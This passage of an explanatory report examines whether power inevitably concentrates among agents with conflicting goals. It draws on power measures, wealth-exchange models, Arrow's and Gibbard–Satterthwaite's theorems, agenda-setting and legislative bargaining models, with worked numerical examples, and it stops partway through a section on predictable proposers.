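# Does power inevitably concentrate when agents want different things? Evidence from game theory and social choice

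## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Political thinkers have long claimed that power inevitably concentrates, meaning that when many agents with different goals have to deal with one another, one or a few of them end up controlling what happens. The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Oligarchy*, an extract from a 1911 book, that every organisation, however democratic its principles, comes to be ruled by a small group of leaders. The American economist Gordon Tullock argued that a junta, a group of officers who seize a state and rule it jointly, tends to end in the dictatorship of one of them. To test either claim, we must first define power, decide what counts as its concentration, and decide how strictly to interpret "inevitably".

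### Power, and what it means for it to concentrate

Power here means an agent's ability to bring about outcomes it prefers when others resist. This is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition, which Domhoff's *Basics of Studying Power* gives as the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, a paper of 1957, turned the idea into a number. Suppose a professor asks a student, Jones, to read a certain book over the holidays, and the chance that Jones reads it is 1 in 100, the same as if the professor had kept quiet. Then the professor threatens to fail Jones, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. Dahl's measure of A's power over B is the difference A's action makes:

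M = P(B responds, if A acts) − P(B responds, if A does not act)

M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the threat and zero for the polite request. The subtraction matters because people often get what they want without having any power. If a bystander "commands" drivers to keep to the right, every driver complies, but M is still zero because they would have done so anyway.

The measure works for one agent, one respondent and one kind of response. Dahl saw no valid way to put all of someone's power on a single scale. For example, a professor can make ten students sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them has more power.

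Anyone who claims that power concentrates has to say what is concentrating. Here, concentration of power means a lasting state in which one agent or a small share of agents controls most outcomes or most of the resources to be divided. Three things can become concentrated: the right to decide, resources, and influence over what others do. These match three of the signs of power that Domhoff tells researchers to look for: who governs, who benefits and who wins when people disagree. Domhoff adds that people in leading positions sometimes have only formal authority. Formal power is what the rules grant, such as votes and office; actual power also includes money, arms, organisation and connections.

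A small example shows how differently votes, voting power and money can be distributed. Three parties hold 3, 4 and 5 votes in a council, and a proposal needs a majority, 7 of the 12. No party can pass a proposal alone, but any two can (3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 5 = 8, 4 + 5 = 9), so all three are equally able to form a majority despite their unequal votes. If one vote moves from the smallest party to the largest, they hold 2, 4 and 6. The two smaller parties together are then one vote short, which gives the largest a veto. In the original council, if the parties with 3 and 4 votes agree to split the budget between them, the party with the most votes gets no money.

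Voters with equal votes can also have unequal power. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, took nine voters with one vote each and assumed that each was equally likely to vote yes or no. A voter's power is then the chance that the other eight split evenly, which is 0.273. If five of the nine agree to be bound by the majority vote among the five, each insider's chance of settling the outcome rises to 0.375 and each outsider's falls to zero, although the committee's rules have not changed. The advantage may not last, because outsiders now have a reason to form their own blocs or lure members away, which Gelman offers as a possible source of political instability. A winning bloc therefore meets only half of the definition of concentration until it has been shown to last.

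Even formal power looks more or less concentrated depending on the index used to measure it. In the United Nations Security Council, a proposal needs the support of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. Abe (2026) points out in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent one on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on the Deegan–Packel index. The Deegan–Packel index counts only coalitions that can pass a proposal but would fail if any member left. Every permanent member belongs to all of these coalitions and each non-permanent member belongs to four in ten, which gives the ratio of 2.5 to 1.

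Abe proposes squaring each member's Deegan–Packel share and adding up the squares. The score is 1 when one member decides alone and 0.067 when fifteen members have equal shares. The Security Council scores about 0.081, which is close to equality even though any one of five states can block a resolution. The formula measures how much the possible majorities overlap, so a reader who cares about blocking will want another measure.

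### Some terms from game theory

Much of the evidence comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's outcome depends on what the others do. A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, such as a tenant in a shared flat who can turn the heating up. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes. For example, a tenant who cares more about a low heating bill than about warmth ranks a cold flat above a warm one. A *coalition* is a set of players acting together, such as two of three tenants who always vote the same way on house rules. A *winning coalition* is one that can impose its choice on the rest.

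An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, or plans of action, in which no player gains by changing only their own. When a concert crowd is standing, anyone who sits down sees only backs, so everyone stays standing, even though they would all see just as well if everyone sat. An arrangement of power can persist for the same reason, even if nobody much likes it.

*Patience* is the weight players give to future payoffs, written as a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a grocer can cheat a regular customer out of $10 today but will then lose the customer's trade, which brings in $2 a week. With a weekly discount factor of δ, the lost trade is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The grocer will stay honest if δ = 0.9, because the lost trade is then worth $18, but will cheat if δ = 0.5, because it is then worth only $2.

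A *commitment problem* arises when an agreement that all would accept fails because someone will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop them. A tenant would pay for a new kitchen if the landlord promised not to raise the rent afterwards. But the new kitchen makes the flat worth more, and without a contract nothing stops the landlord from raising the rent. The tenant expects this and keeps the old kitchen. A ruler who offers rivals safety if they disarm has the same problem, because once they disarm they cannot hold the ruler to the promise.

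### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The strongest version of the claim is that power concentrates in every game where agents want different things. A single counterexample is enough to show that this version is false. Suppose two children share a cake every Sunday, and one cuts while the other chooses. Their preferences conflict because each wants the bigger piece, yet each gets half every week.

Michels wrote about organisations, not games in general, but he allowed no exceptions among them: oligarchy "affects every organization, be it socialist or even anarchist". One large organisation whose members kept lasting control would refute this, but Michels's definitions may not allow such an organisation to exist. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, endorses the sociologist S. M. Lipset's objection that Michels treated any separation between leaders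 and followers as the negation of democracy. By that standard, every body with delegates is an oligarchy by definition, and no evidence could count against the law. In this report, having leaders does not count as concentration unless they control most outcomes and continue to do so.

A more modest claim is that power concentrates in almost all games of some class. Mathematicians call such a result generic, meaning that exceptions occur only at special values of the parameters. Papazyan (2025) uses the word in roughly this sense in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*. In Papazyan's model, players accumulate power to improve their chances in conflicts over resources, and in large enough societies power "generically" ends up with a few players. An isolated counterexample does not refute such a result, so a critic needs either a case of dispersed power that survives small changes in the payoffs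 and the rules, or a reason to think that real societies lie outside the class. For example, Papazyan assumes that the chance of victory depends on the difference between rivals' power. If in real societies it depends on the ratio instead, the theorem is still correct but does not apply to them.

Papazyan also assumes that nothing checks political competition, so "inevitable" can also mean true in the long run unless something intervenes. The clearest example is the yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002. Identical agents meet in random pairs, and a fair coin decides which one takes a random fraction of the *poorer* agent's wealth from the other. Although no agent has an advantage, Börgers and Greengard (2023) prove in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* that one agent ends up owning everything with probability one.

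This happens because each gain or loss is a percentage of what the poorer agent currently holds. A poor agent with 100 coins who loses a fifth and then wins a fifth goes to 80 and then 96. Winning first also leaves the agent with 96, after a rise to 120. The poorer agent therefore falls behind even with equal wins and losses, and then has less to stake on recovering.

If every agent pays a fixed fraction of its wealth in tax at each step and the proceeds are shared equally, no agent can end up with everything, however low the tax, because everyone always receives something. But with 100 agents and a tax of 1 per cent, each is guaranteed only a ten-thousandth of all wealth. An intervention that prevents one agent from owning everything may also not prevent a small group from owning much of it. Börgers and Greengard also cite work by Boghosian and colleagues on a variant in which the richer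 party is more likely to win each exchange. In that variant, only a tax above a certain threshold prevents oligarchy, in which a vanishingly small share of the population holds a substantial share of the wealth.

Refuting a long-run claim requires a system that stayed undisturbed for long enough and did not drift towards concentration. Unless the claimant says beforehand how long is long enough and what counts as a disturbance, any egalitarian society can be dismissed as one that has not had enough time or one that was disturbed. If nearly every system is disturbed, even a true long-run claim gives little idea of what to expect.

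The weakest of the four claims is that concentration is a common tendency. Michels sometimes put it this way too ("Organization implies the tendency to oligarchy") and allowed that education might counteract the tendency. Single cases can neither confirm nor refute this claim. It would be refuted if, over a fair sample of groups, power spread out about as often as it concentrated. Michels's sample was far from fair, because he based his argument chiefly on the German Social Democratic Party. Vassilev, in the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, judges the law hard to confirm or refute decisively, and reports the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's verdict that it is at best a "bronze law". Some of that difficulty comes from switching between the strong and weak meanings of the law.

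### Human nature or the structure of the game

If power concentrates in some setting, one explanation is that people crave it. Another is that the situation rewards those who gather power, or punishes those who do not, whatever they are like.

This dispute is sharpest in the study of international politics, and Mearsheimer sets it out in *Liberal talk, realist thinking*. Hans Morgenthau held that states seek power because their leaders are born with a limitless will to power. Kenneth Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. Since no higher authority protects them and power is the best means of survival, even states without ambition must compete for it. Mearsheimer agrees with Waltz about the cause but expects every great power to aim at dominance, whereas Waltz thought a prudent state would stop short of it because other states would join forces against any that grew too strong. A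 structural explanation therefore does not by itself favour concentration, since the lack of a higher authority may drive states to accumulate power and also drive their neighbours to stop them.

Watching states will not settle whether Morgenthau or Mearsheimer is right, because both expect great powers to seek power relentlessly. What could tell the explanations apart is a change in one factor at a time. Keep the game and change the agents: if power concentrates just as much among the timid, or among programs that act at random, then ambition was not necessary. Keep the agents and change the game: if the same people let power gather under one set of rules and keep it spread out under another, their nature cannot be the whole explanation. ("Game" here means the rules: who can act, what they can do and what follows. In formal game theory the players' payoffs are part of the game as well, so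 that changing what they want already changes the game.)

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) is a famous precedent for changing the agents. Gode and Sunder replaced human traders in an auction with programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only from buying above their valuation or selling below their cost. The auctions still achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, which Gode and Sunder attributed to the structure of the market rather than the minds of the traders. Their result concerns efficiency, not power. It also shows where the method can go wrong, because the ban on trading at a loss may be a rule of the market or a bit of good sense built into the traders.

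In the yard-sale model, both halves of the test show that structure alone explains the concentration of wealth. The agents have no motives, yet one of them still ends up with everything. If some agents are more cautious and stake less, each agent's chance of being the last owner still equals their starting share of the wealth. Adding a tax without changing the agents stops any one of them from taking everything. Ambition can still matter in a parliament or a party, where people who want power can also try to rewrite the rules. Michels thought that office changes the character of those who hold it, but that oligarchy depends "still more" on the practical needs of organisation.

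Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the claim. A theorem or model shows what follows from its assumptions, and a simulation shows what happens in the cases its programmers ran, but none of them can show that real societies meet those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can show what a change of rules causes among their participants. *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* (Falk and Heckman, 2009) defends experiments as a source of this kind of causal knowledge against complaints about realism. Archaeological and historical records show what real societies did over centuries, but they seldom isolate the causes.

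## Theorems about combining different preferences

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its best-known theorems, whose proofs are undisputed, reach conclusions about dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Whether they imply that power has to concentrate in real politics depends on what "dictator" means in them and on whether real societies meet their conditions.

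The subject goes back to a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three people rank three options:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority voting can fail to produce a best option even when each person's ranking is sensible. If three people rank options A, B and C, two of them may prefer A to B, two may prefer B to C, and two may prefer C to A. Majority voting then puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is known as a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

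This can happen only when there are three or more options. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves May's 1952 theorem that, when an odd number of voters choose between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because a voter moved it up in their ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

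In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the now-standard version of this theorem.

There are n people and at least three options. Write xRᵢy if person i likes x at least as much as y, and xPᵢy if person i strictly prefers x. A *profile* is a list of everyone's rankings, (R₁, …, Rₙ), and ties are allowable. A rule f turns each profile into a social preference, with R for "at least as good as" and P for "better than". "Society ranks x above y" is shorthand for xPy. The conditions are:

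- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever people happen to prefer: f has a value for every possible profile.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle: for all x, y and z, either xRy or yRx, and if xRy and yRz, then xRz.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers x to y, so does society: if xPᵢy for every i, then xPy.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How society ranks x and y depends only on how people rank x and y: if Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree about x and y for every i, then R and R* agree about x and y.
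- *Non-dictatorship.* Nobody's strict preferences always become society's: there is no person d such that, in every profile and for all x and y, xP_d y implies xPy.

Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails in Condorcet's example. By Arrow's theorem, every rule fails at least one condition, so any rule that meets the first four has an Arrow dictator.

### From everyone down to one person

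A group is *decisive* if society ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever other people want. By weak Pareto, the group of all n people is decisive. An Arrow dictator is a decisive group of one. The main step of the proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

Take a decisive group G and split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each. Since the rule must work for every profile, it must work for this one:

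| Who | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | x > y > z |
| G₂ | z > x > y |
| Everyone else | y > z > x |

These are Condorcet's three rankings again, with groups in place of people. Everyone in G prefers x to y, so society ranks x above y. The next question is how society ranks x and z.

Suppose society ranks x above z. Only the members of G₁ prefer x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x, so G₁ has prevailed on this pair. By independence, it will prevail in every profile where individuals have these same preferences between x and z, however they rank y.

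Suppose instead that society ranks z at least as high as x. Since it ranks x above y, it must rank z above y, or the result would not be an ordering. But only the members of G₂ prefer z to y, so G₂ has prevailed over everyone else on that pair.

Either way, one part of G has won on one pair against the opposition of everyone else. The next step, which Grossi calls the contagion lemma, is to show that such a group wins on every pair. Suppose the group is G₁, which gets x over z, and let w be any other option. Suppose also that the members of G₁ rank x > z > w, and everyone else puts z above both x and w. Society ranks x above z because G₁ wins on that pair, and z above w because everyone agrees on it, so it ranks x above w. The outsiders could rank x and w in either order, and by independence society's ranking of that pair depends only on how individuals rank it, so G₁ gets x over w whatever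 the outsiders want. Similarly, if the members of G₁ rank w > x > z and everyone else puts w and z above x, then G₁ gets w over z. Repeating these two moves covers every pair, which makes G₁ decisive. The same argument works for G₂, starting from z over y.

The smaller group can now be split again. Repeatedly halving a committee of seven leaves a decisive group of at most four people, then two, then one. A million people take at most 20 splits. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) uses the same argument but removes one person at a time, which is slower. Both methods end with a single decisive person because the number of people is finite. The argument doesn't identify this person, because that depends on the rule, and we know only that the rule meets the conditions.

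### Weaker conditions and vetoes

Social ordering is the obvious condition to relax, because it requires indifference to be transitive: if society is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, it must be indifferent between A and C. Individual indifference doesn't always work this way. Most people cannot feel the difference between a room at 20.0 degrees and one at 20.2, or between 20.2 and 20.4, and so on up the scale, but they can tell 20 from 25. It is therefore unclear why society's indifference should have to be transitive.

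Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written around 1969, requires only society's strict preferences to be transitive. He proves that every rule meeting the remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy", a term that refers to the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to stop its business. Under such a rule, one group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can block society from ranking an option above one that the member prefers. If the group has only one member, that person is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

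The vetoes arise because one step of the contraction argument can fail when indifference need not be transitive. To show that G₂ was decisive, that step inferred "z is better than y" from "z is at least as good as x" and "x is better than y". The inference may not hold if society is indifferent between x and z. Suppose a decisive group of two or more contains no smaller decisive group, and let G₁ be a single member, Ann. If society ranked x above z, Ann would be decisive alone, and if it ranked z above x, the rest of the group would be decisive without her. Neither is possible, so society must be indifferent between x and z. Ann is the only person who prefers x to z, so she has blocked everyone else from getting z ranked above x.

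The oligarchy can be the whole society. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, illustrate this with a rule by the economist Amartya Sen, under which society is indifferent between two options whenever two people disagree about them. Suppose three people rank x > y > z, y > x > z and x > z > y. Society prefers x to z, because everyone does, but is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, because one person dissents on each pair. Everyone has an equal say, but in Gibbard's words, decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". A deadlocked society usually ends up with the default, so equal vetoes favour people who are already content with it.

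Duddy and Piggins also describe a milder veto, which is possible if social preferences come in degrees. If two out of three people prefer x to y, then "x is socially better than y" is true to degree 2/3. A dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but cannot push it to 0. This makes the oligarchy of everyone look less alarming, although a group that has to act must still decide whether 2/3 is enough.

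A still weaker requirement is that strict social preferences never form a cycle. If society ranks x above y and y above z, it need not rank x above z, but it cannot rank z above x. This guarantees that some option is unbeaten. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that if there are more options than people, and Arrow's conditions on domain, independence and unanimity hold, at least one person can still veto some pairwise decisions. The share of pairs that this person can veto approaches 100 per cent as the number of options grows without limit.

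Blair and Pollak's theorem applies more directly to committees than to national elections, where voters far outnumber candidates. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses a related theorem for larger groups, which Blau and Deb proved in 1977. It also requires that the rule treat all options alike and never count extra support against an option. If the voters are divided into at least as many groups as there are options, at least one group has a veto. With five candidates and five groups of equal size, at least one of the groups, containing a fifth of the electorate, has a veto. If the rule also treats all voters alike, any fifth of the electorate has a veto.

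Under a supermajority rule, society ranks x above y only if more than a share q of the voters do. With m options, voters' preferences can form a cycle in which (m − 1)/m of them support each link, as two-thirds do in Condorcet's cycle. To rule out cycles, q must therefore be at least (m − 1)/m. That means requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for three options and more than nine-tenths for ten, so with ten options, one-tenth of the voters can block any decision. Under a rule like this, adding options makes it harder for anyone to get anything done, because smaller minorities can block decisions, but it does not hand power to a few.

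### Rewards for lying about preferences

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as known, but voters can lie about them to change the result. In a Borda count with four candidates, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, then two, then one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first of three voters ranks A > B > C > D and the other two rank B > A > C > D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter pretends to rank B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins.

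The other two can retaliate by putting A last as well. B and C then tie for first with 9 points each, although nobody honestly ranked C higher than third.

In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every rule has this weakness. In the version that Demuynck (2025), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, proves, a rule Φ picks one winner from each profile of rankings without ties. It must meet two conditions:

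- *Unanimity.* If everyone ranks a first, a wins.
- *Strategy-proofness.* Lying never pays: if person i's honest ranking Pᵢ makes a win and a false one, Pᵢ′, would make b win instead, then aPᵢb.

With three or more options, any rule that meets both conditions always picks the favourite of one particular person. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves this using the same approach as Arrow's proof, shrinking a decisive group until one person is left.

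So a group that chooses among three or more options by such a rule, and respects unanimity, must either let one person decide or sometimes reward lying. Most electorates tolerate some lying. This is far from rule by one person, but it can widen the gap between formal and actual power, because voters need to know roughly how others will vote to benefit from lying. A party with good polling and disciplined supporters may therefore get more influence from the same number of votes than people who vote on their own.

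### Is an Arrow dictator a ruler?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea. Even if Riker was right, it would not follow that some person or group holds power instead of the people. The theorem would support that conclusion only if the dictator it describes were something like a real dictator.

Arrow's definition of a dictator requires only that society's strict preferences always match those of one person, which can happen without that person causing anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zelig has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. He is on a committee of three that decides by majority vote, so he and his neighbour always form a majority. Whatever Zelig prefers therefore wins, which makes him an Arrow dictator, even though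 he only copies his neighbour and any power over the committee belongs to whoever assigns the seats.

A fair objection is that Zelig's committee breaks Arrow's first condition, since Zelig can never disagree with both of the others. When every profile is possible, an Arrow dictator prevails even when everyone else wants the opposite, which is much closer to power in the ordinary sense. The dictator also has the most power possible on Dahl's measure, because the outcome depends entirely on the dictator's ranking.

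But the theorem concerns a formula that turns rankings into a result, and the person whose ranking counts need not be the person who runs the formula. A town council could rank all its building projects by copying the survey answers of one resident, whom it picked years ago and never told. She would be an Arrow dictator, even though she could not give orders and the council could replace her at any time. Conversely, a general might decide everything in a country except the date of the harvest festival, which the villages choose by vote. He would not be an Arrow dictator, because the villages could overrule his preference between two dates. Being an Arrow dictator is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling most outcomes for a long time.

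Arrow's theorem also does not imply that one person will rule. Arrow proved that five conditions cannot all hold together, but not that non-dictatorship must be the one that fails. Majority voting on pairs violates social ordering instead, and the Borda count violates independence. In the example above, A overtakes B under the Borda count although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B. Predicting a dictator would require the extra premise that societies always keep the other four conditions, and these familiar voting rules are counterexamples to it.

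### Ways out

If people's preferences are not too diverse, majority voting can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. The most useful case is *single-peaked* preferences. The options lie along a line, such as from cheap to expensive or from left to right. Each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose the five members of a village hall have to set an annual fee, and their favourite fees are $10, $20, $30, $60 and $100. The median is $30. Against $60, or any higher fee, $30 wins the votes of the members who favour $10, $20 and $30. Against $20, or any lower fee, it wins the votes of those who favour $30, $60 and $100. So $30 beats everything else. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this holds in general: with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting produces a ranking without cycles,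 and the median voter's favourite comes top. (With an even number, adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking restores the result.)

The median member can move the village hall's fee only between $20 and $60, the favourites of the members on either side of her. If she changes her mind and wants $35, the fee becomes $35. But if she wants $80, the favourites are now $10, $20, $60, $80 and $100, so the fee is $60. With the original favourites, the member who wants $100 gains nothing by asking for $500, because the fee stays at $30.

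This approach gives up unrestricted domain, and ruling out a few unlikely profiles is not generally enough. Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 ways (6 × 6 × 6), each of which is a profile. *On the Size of Minimum Super Arrovian Domains* (Dasgupta, 1999) shows that 19 well-chosen profiles are enough to produce Arrow's impossibility, and that adding more profiles does not remove it. People's preferences therefore need a common structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves preferences toward one.

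Discussion is unlikely to help when the question is who gets what. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have to divide $100 by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible:

| Proposal | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60 | $40 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Z | $40 | $0 | $60 |

Bob and Cat prefer Y to X, Ann and Cat prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Bob prefer X to Z. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no ordering of the three proposals makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. Single-peaked preferences are therefore least available as a way to avoid cycles in disputes over the distribution of resources, which are central to any claim about concentration.

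Another approach is to ask people how strongly they feel. Arrow excluded this information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. To see what it can do, give the three people in Condorcet's example scores from 0 to 10:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 11 |

Adding up the scores breaks the cycle, and B wins. But if person 3 uses a scale from 0 to 100, and so gives 50, 0 and 100, then C wins with 101. The total is meaningful only if one person's points are comparable with another's. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we measure how strongly each person feels, unless those measurements are comparable between people.

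If an odd number of voters grade each option with words such as "good" and "poor", the group can rank the options by their median grades. This method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, once they are adapted to allow grades as inputs. Late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out this possibility. But the voters have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable", a similar impossibility theorem applies.

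The remaining option is to accept that majority preferences sometimes form cycles. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) shows that any rule meeting Arrow's conditions other than social ordering must, for some combination of individual preferences, produce a cycle that runs through every option. With ten candidates, a cycle among three might still leave a fourth who beats them all, but a cycle through all ten leaves no usable ranking.

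A group can resolve a cycle of majority preferences by disregarding the weakest majority in it. Suppose A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 10. Under Split Cycle, the rule that Holliday and Pacuit favour, C's narrow win does not count as a defeat, so A is the only unbeaten candidate. This rule violates two of Arrow's conditions. A does not defeat C either, so the result is not a full ranking, and whether C defeats A depends on votes about B, which violates independence. Holliday and Pacuit show that weakening only one of these conditions in the way their rule does would not rule out someone with a veto. Their rule can also leave several candidates unbeaten, as in Condorcet's original example, where all the margins are equal. The group then needs a tie-breaker, such as a lottery.

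Cycles make it hard for any majority to entrench itself, though they are usually seen as a defect of majority rule. When Ann and Bob agree on X, Cat can offer Bob $60 instead of $40, and when Bob and Cat agree on Y, Ann can win Cat over in the same way. No pair is secure as long as anyone may make a new proposal. But if one person decides which proposals come to a vote and when voting stops, that person can use the cycle to get the split they want.

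## Models of voting and control of the agenda

The *agenda setter* is the player who chooses what the members vote on, and the *default* is the outcome that stands if no proposal passes. Every voter in the models below has one vote, and only one model gives any voter a veto. Even so, the results range from equal shares over time to one player taking everything.

### Leading a majority step by step

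The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 how far an agenda setter can lead a majority when there is more than one issue. Suppose three councillors have to set a budget for roads and schools, in millions of dollars. Ann would like to spend 24 on roads and 24 on schools, Bob 36 and 24, and Cat 30 and 36. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph with roads on one axis and schools on the other. The default is 30 for roads and 28 for schools. The clerk, who sets the agenda, puts three proposals to the vote, each against the winner of the previous vote:

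| Budget (roads, schools) | Distance from Ann's ideal | From Bob's | From Cat's | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 30, 28 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.0 | |
| First proposal: 24, 31 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 | Ann, Cat |
| Second proposal: 37, 37 | 18.4 | 13.0 | 7.1 | Bob, Cat |
| Third proposal: 32, 12 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 24.1 | Ann, Bob |

Every proposal passes two votes to one, yet all three councillors end up further from their ideals than they started. Schools get half of what even Ann and Bob wanted. McKelvey proved that with two or more issues, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless the voters' ideals form an unusually symmetrical pattern.

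The councillors make this easy by treating each vote as if it were the last. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) contrasts McKelvey's short-sighted voters with the far-sighted ones that Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast studied in 1984. Suppose the clerk has to publish the three proposals in advance and the councillors look ahead. The third proposal can beat only the second, so a vote for the second leads to the third. Ann and Cat both prefer the first proposal to the third, so they accept the first and reject the rest. Shepsle and Weingast proved that, with a fixed list and far-sighted voters, the setter can reach only policies at most two majority votes away from the default.

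The earlier conclusion that foresight protects voters depends on the fixed list, and it fails in many cases if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. A legislature where nobody controls the agenda for long is a useful place to start.

### Bargaining when chance picks the proposer

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the standard model of bargaining in a legislature. An odd number of members, n, have to divide a sum of 1. A random draw picks one of them to propose a division, which the others cannot amend. If a majority accepts the proposal, the game ends. If not, the draw repeats until a proposal passes. All members have the same discount factor, δ.

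The proposer's share follows in a few steps, if members ignore past offers and votes and so behave the same way in every round:

- Before the draw, all members have the same prospects. Since the first proposal passes in equilibrium, nothing goes to waste, and each expects a share of 1/n.
- If a proposal fails, everyone is back in that position one round later, which is worth δ/n now. A member therefore accepts any offer of at least δ/n.
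- The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own. The cheapest way to get them is to offer exactly δ/n to that many members and nothing to the others.
- The proposer keeps the rest, which is 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

With three members and δ = 1, the proposer keeps 1 − 2/6, or two-thirds, one partner gets a third and the other member gets nothing. Impatient partners accept less, so if δ = 0.6, the proposer keeps 80 per cent. In a legislature of 101 members with δ = 1, the proposer keeps 50.5 per cent, fifty partners get about 1 per cent each and fifty members get nothing. The proposer's share always exceeds half. It shrinks as the legislature grows, but its ratio to each partner's share rises, from 2 with three members to 51 with 101.

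The proposer's advantage comes from being able to leave some members out. If every member had to agree, the proposer would have to give each of the other n − 1 members δ/n. In a group of three patient members, the proposer would then keep only a third.

The members have equal prospects even though each division is very unequal. With three patient members, each is equally likely to propose and get two-thirds of the budget, to be the partner and get a third, or to get nothing, so each member's average share is (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/3. Over 30 yearly budgets, each can expect a total of about ten budgets, although some member takes two-thirds each year. Power is concentrated within each round, but the member who holds it changes over time, so this legislature does not meet the definition of concentration unless something keeps the same member as proposer.

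A higher chance of being chosen as proposer does not always help a member. Suppose Ann is more likely than the others to propose next. She expects more if today's proposal fails, so she must be offered a larger share to vote for it, and Bob, today's proposer, will prefer to seek Cat's vote. Lee and Sethi study this effect in *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* and note that a greater chance of proposing can backfire because it makes a member less likely to be in the winning coalition. Majority bargaining therefore has a built-in check on strong members, at least while weaker partners are available.

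The two-thirds result also depends on members ignoring the past. In a legislature of at least five sufficiently patient members who can respond to earlier offers and votes, any division can be an equilibrium. For example, members could sustain an equal split by rejecting a greedy proposal and later rewarding those who rejected it. Economists usually exclude such equilibria because they require more coordination. This is a reasonable way to get a definite prediction, but it isn't evidence that real legislators ignore the past. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) reports laboratory experiments in which proposers had much less power than the model predicts, because partners refused small shares.

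### Knowing who will propose next

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, nobody knows who the next proposer will be. Members of real legislatures can often predict this, because there is a published calendar, a rotating right to propose or a chair with known allies. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that the first proposer can take everything if members know even one round ahead who will propose next.

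Suppose Ann is proposing how to split a sum of money with Bob and Cat, and everyone knows that Bob will propose next if her proposal fails. If there are only two rounds and everyone gets nothing when both proposals fail, Bob would take the whole sum in the second round. Cat therefore gets nothing by rejecting Ann's proposal, so Ann can win Cat's vote by offering a penny, or even nothing.

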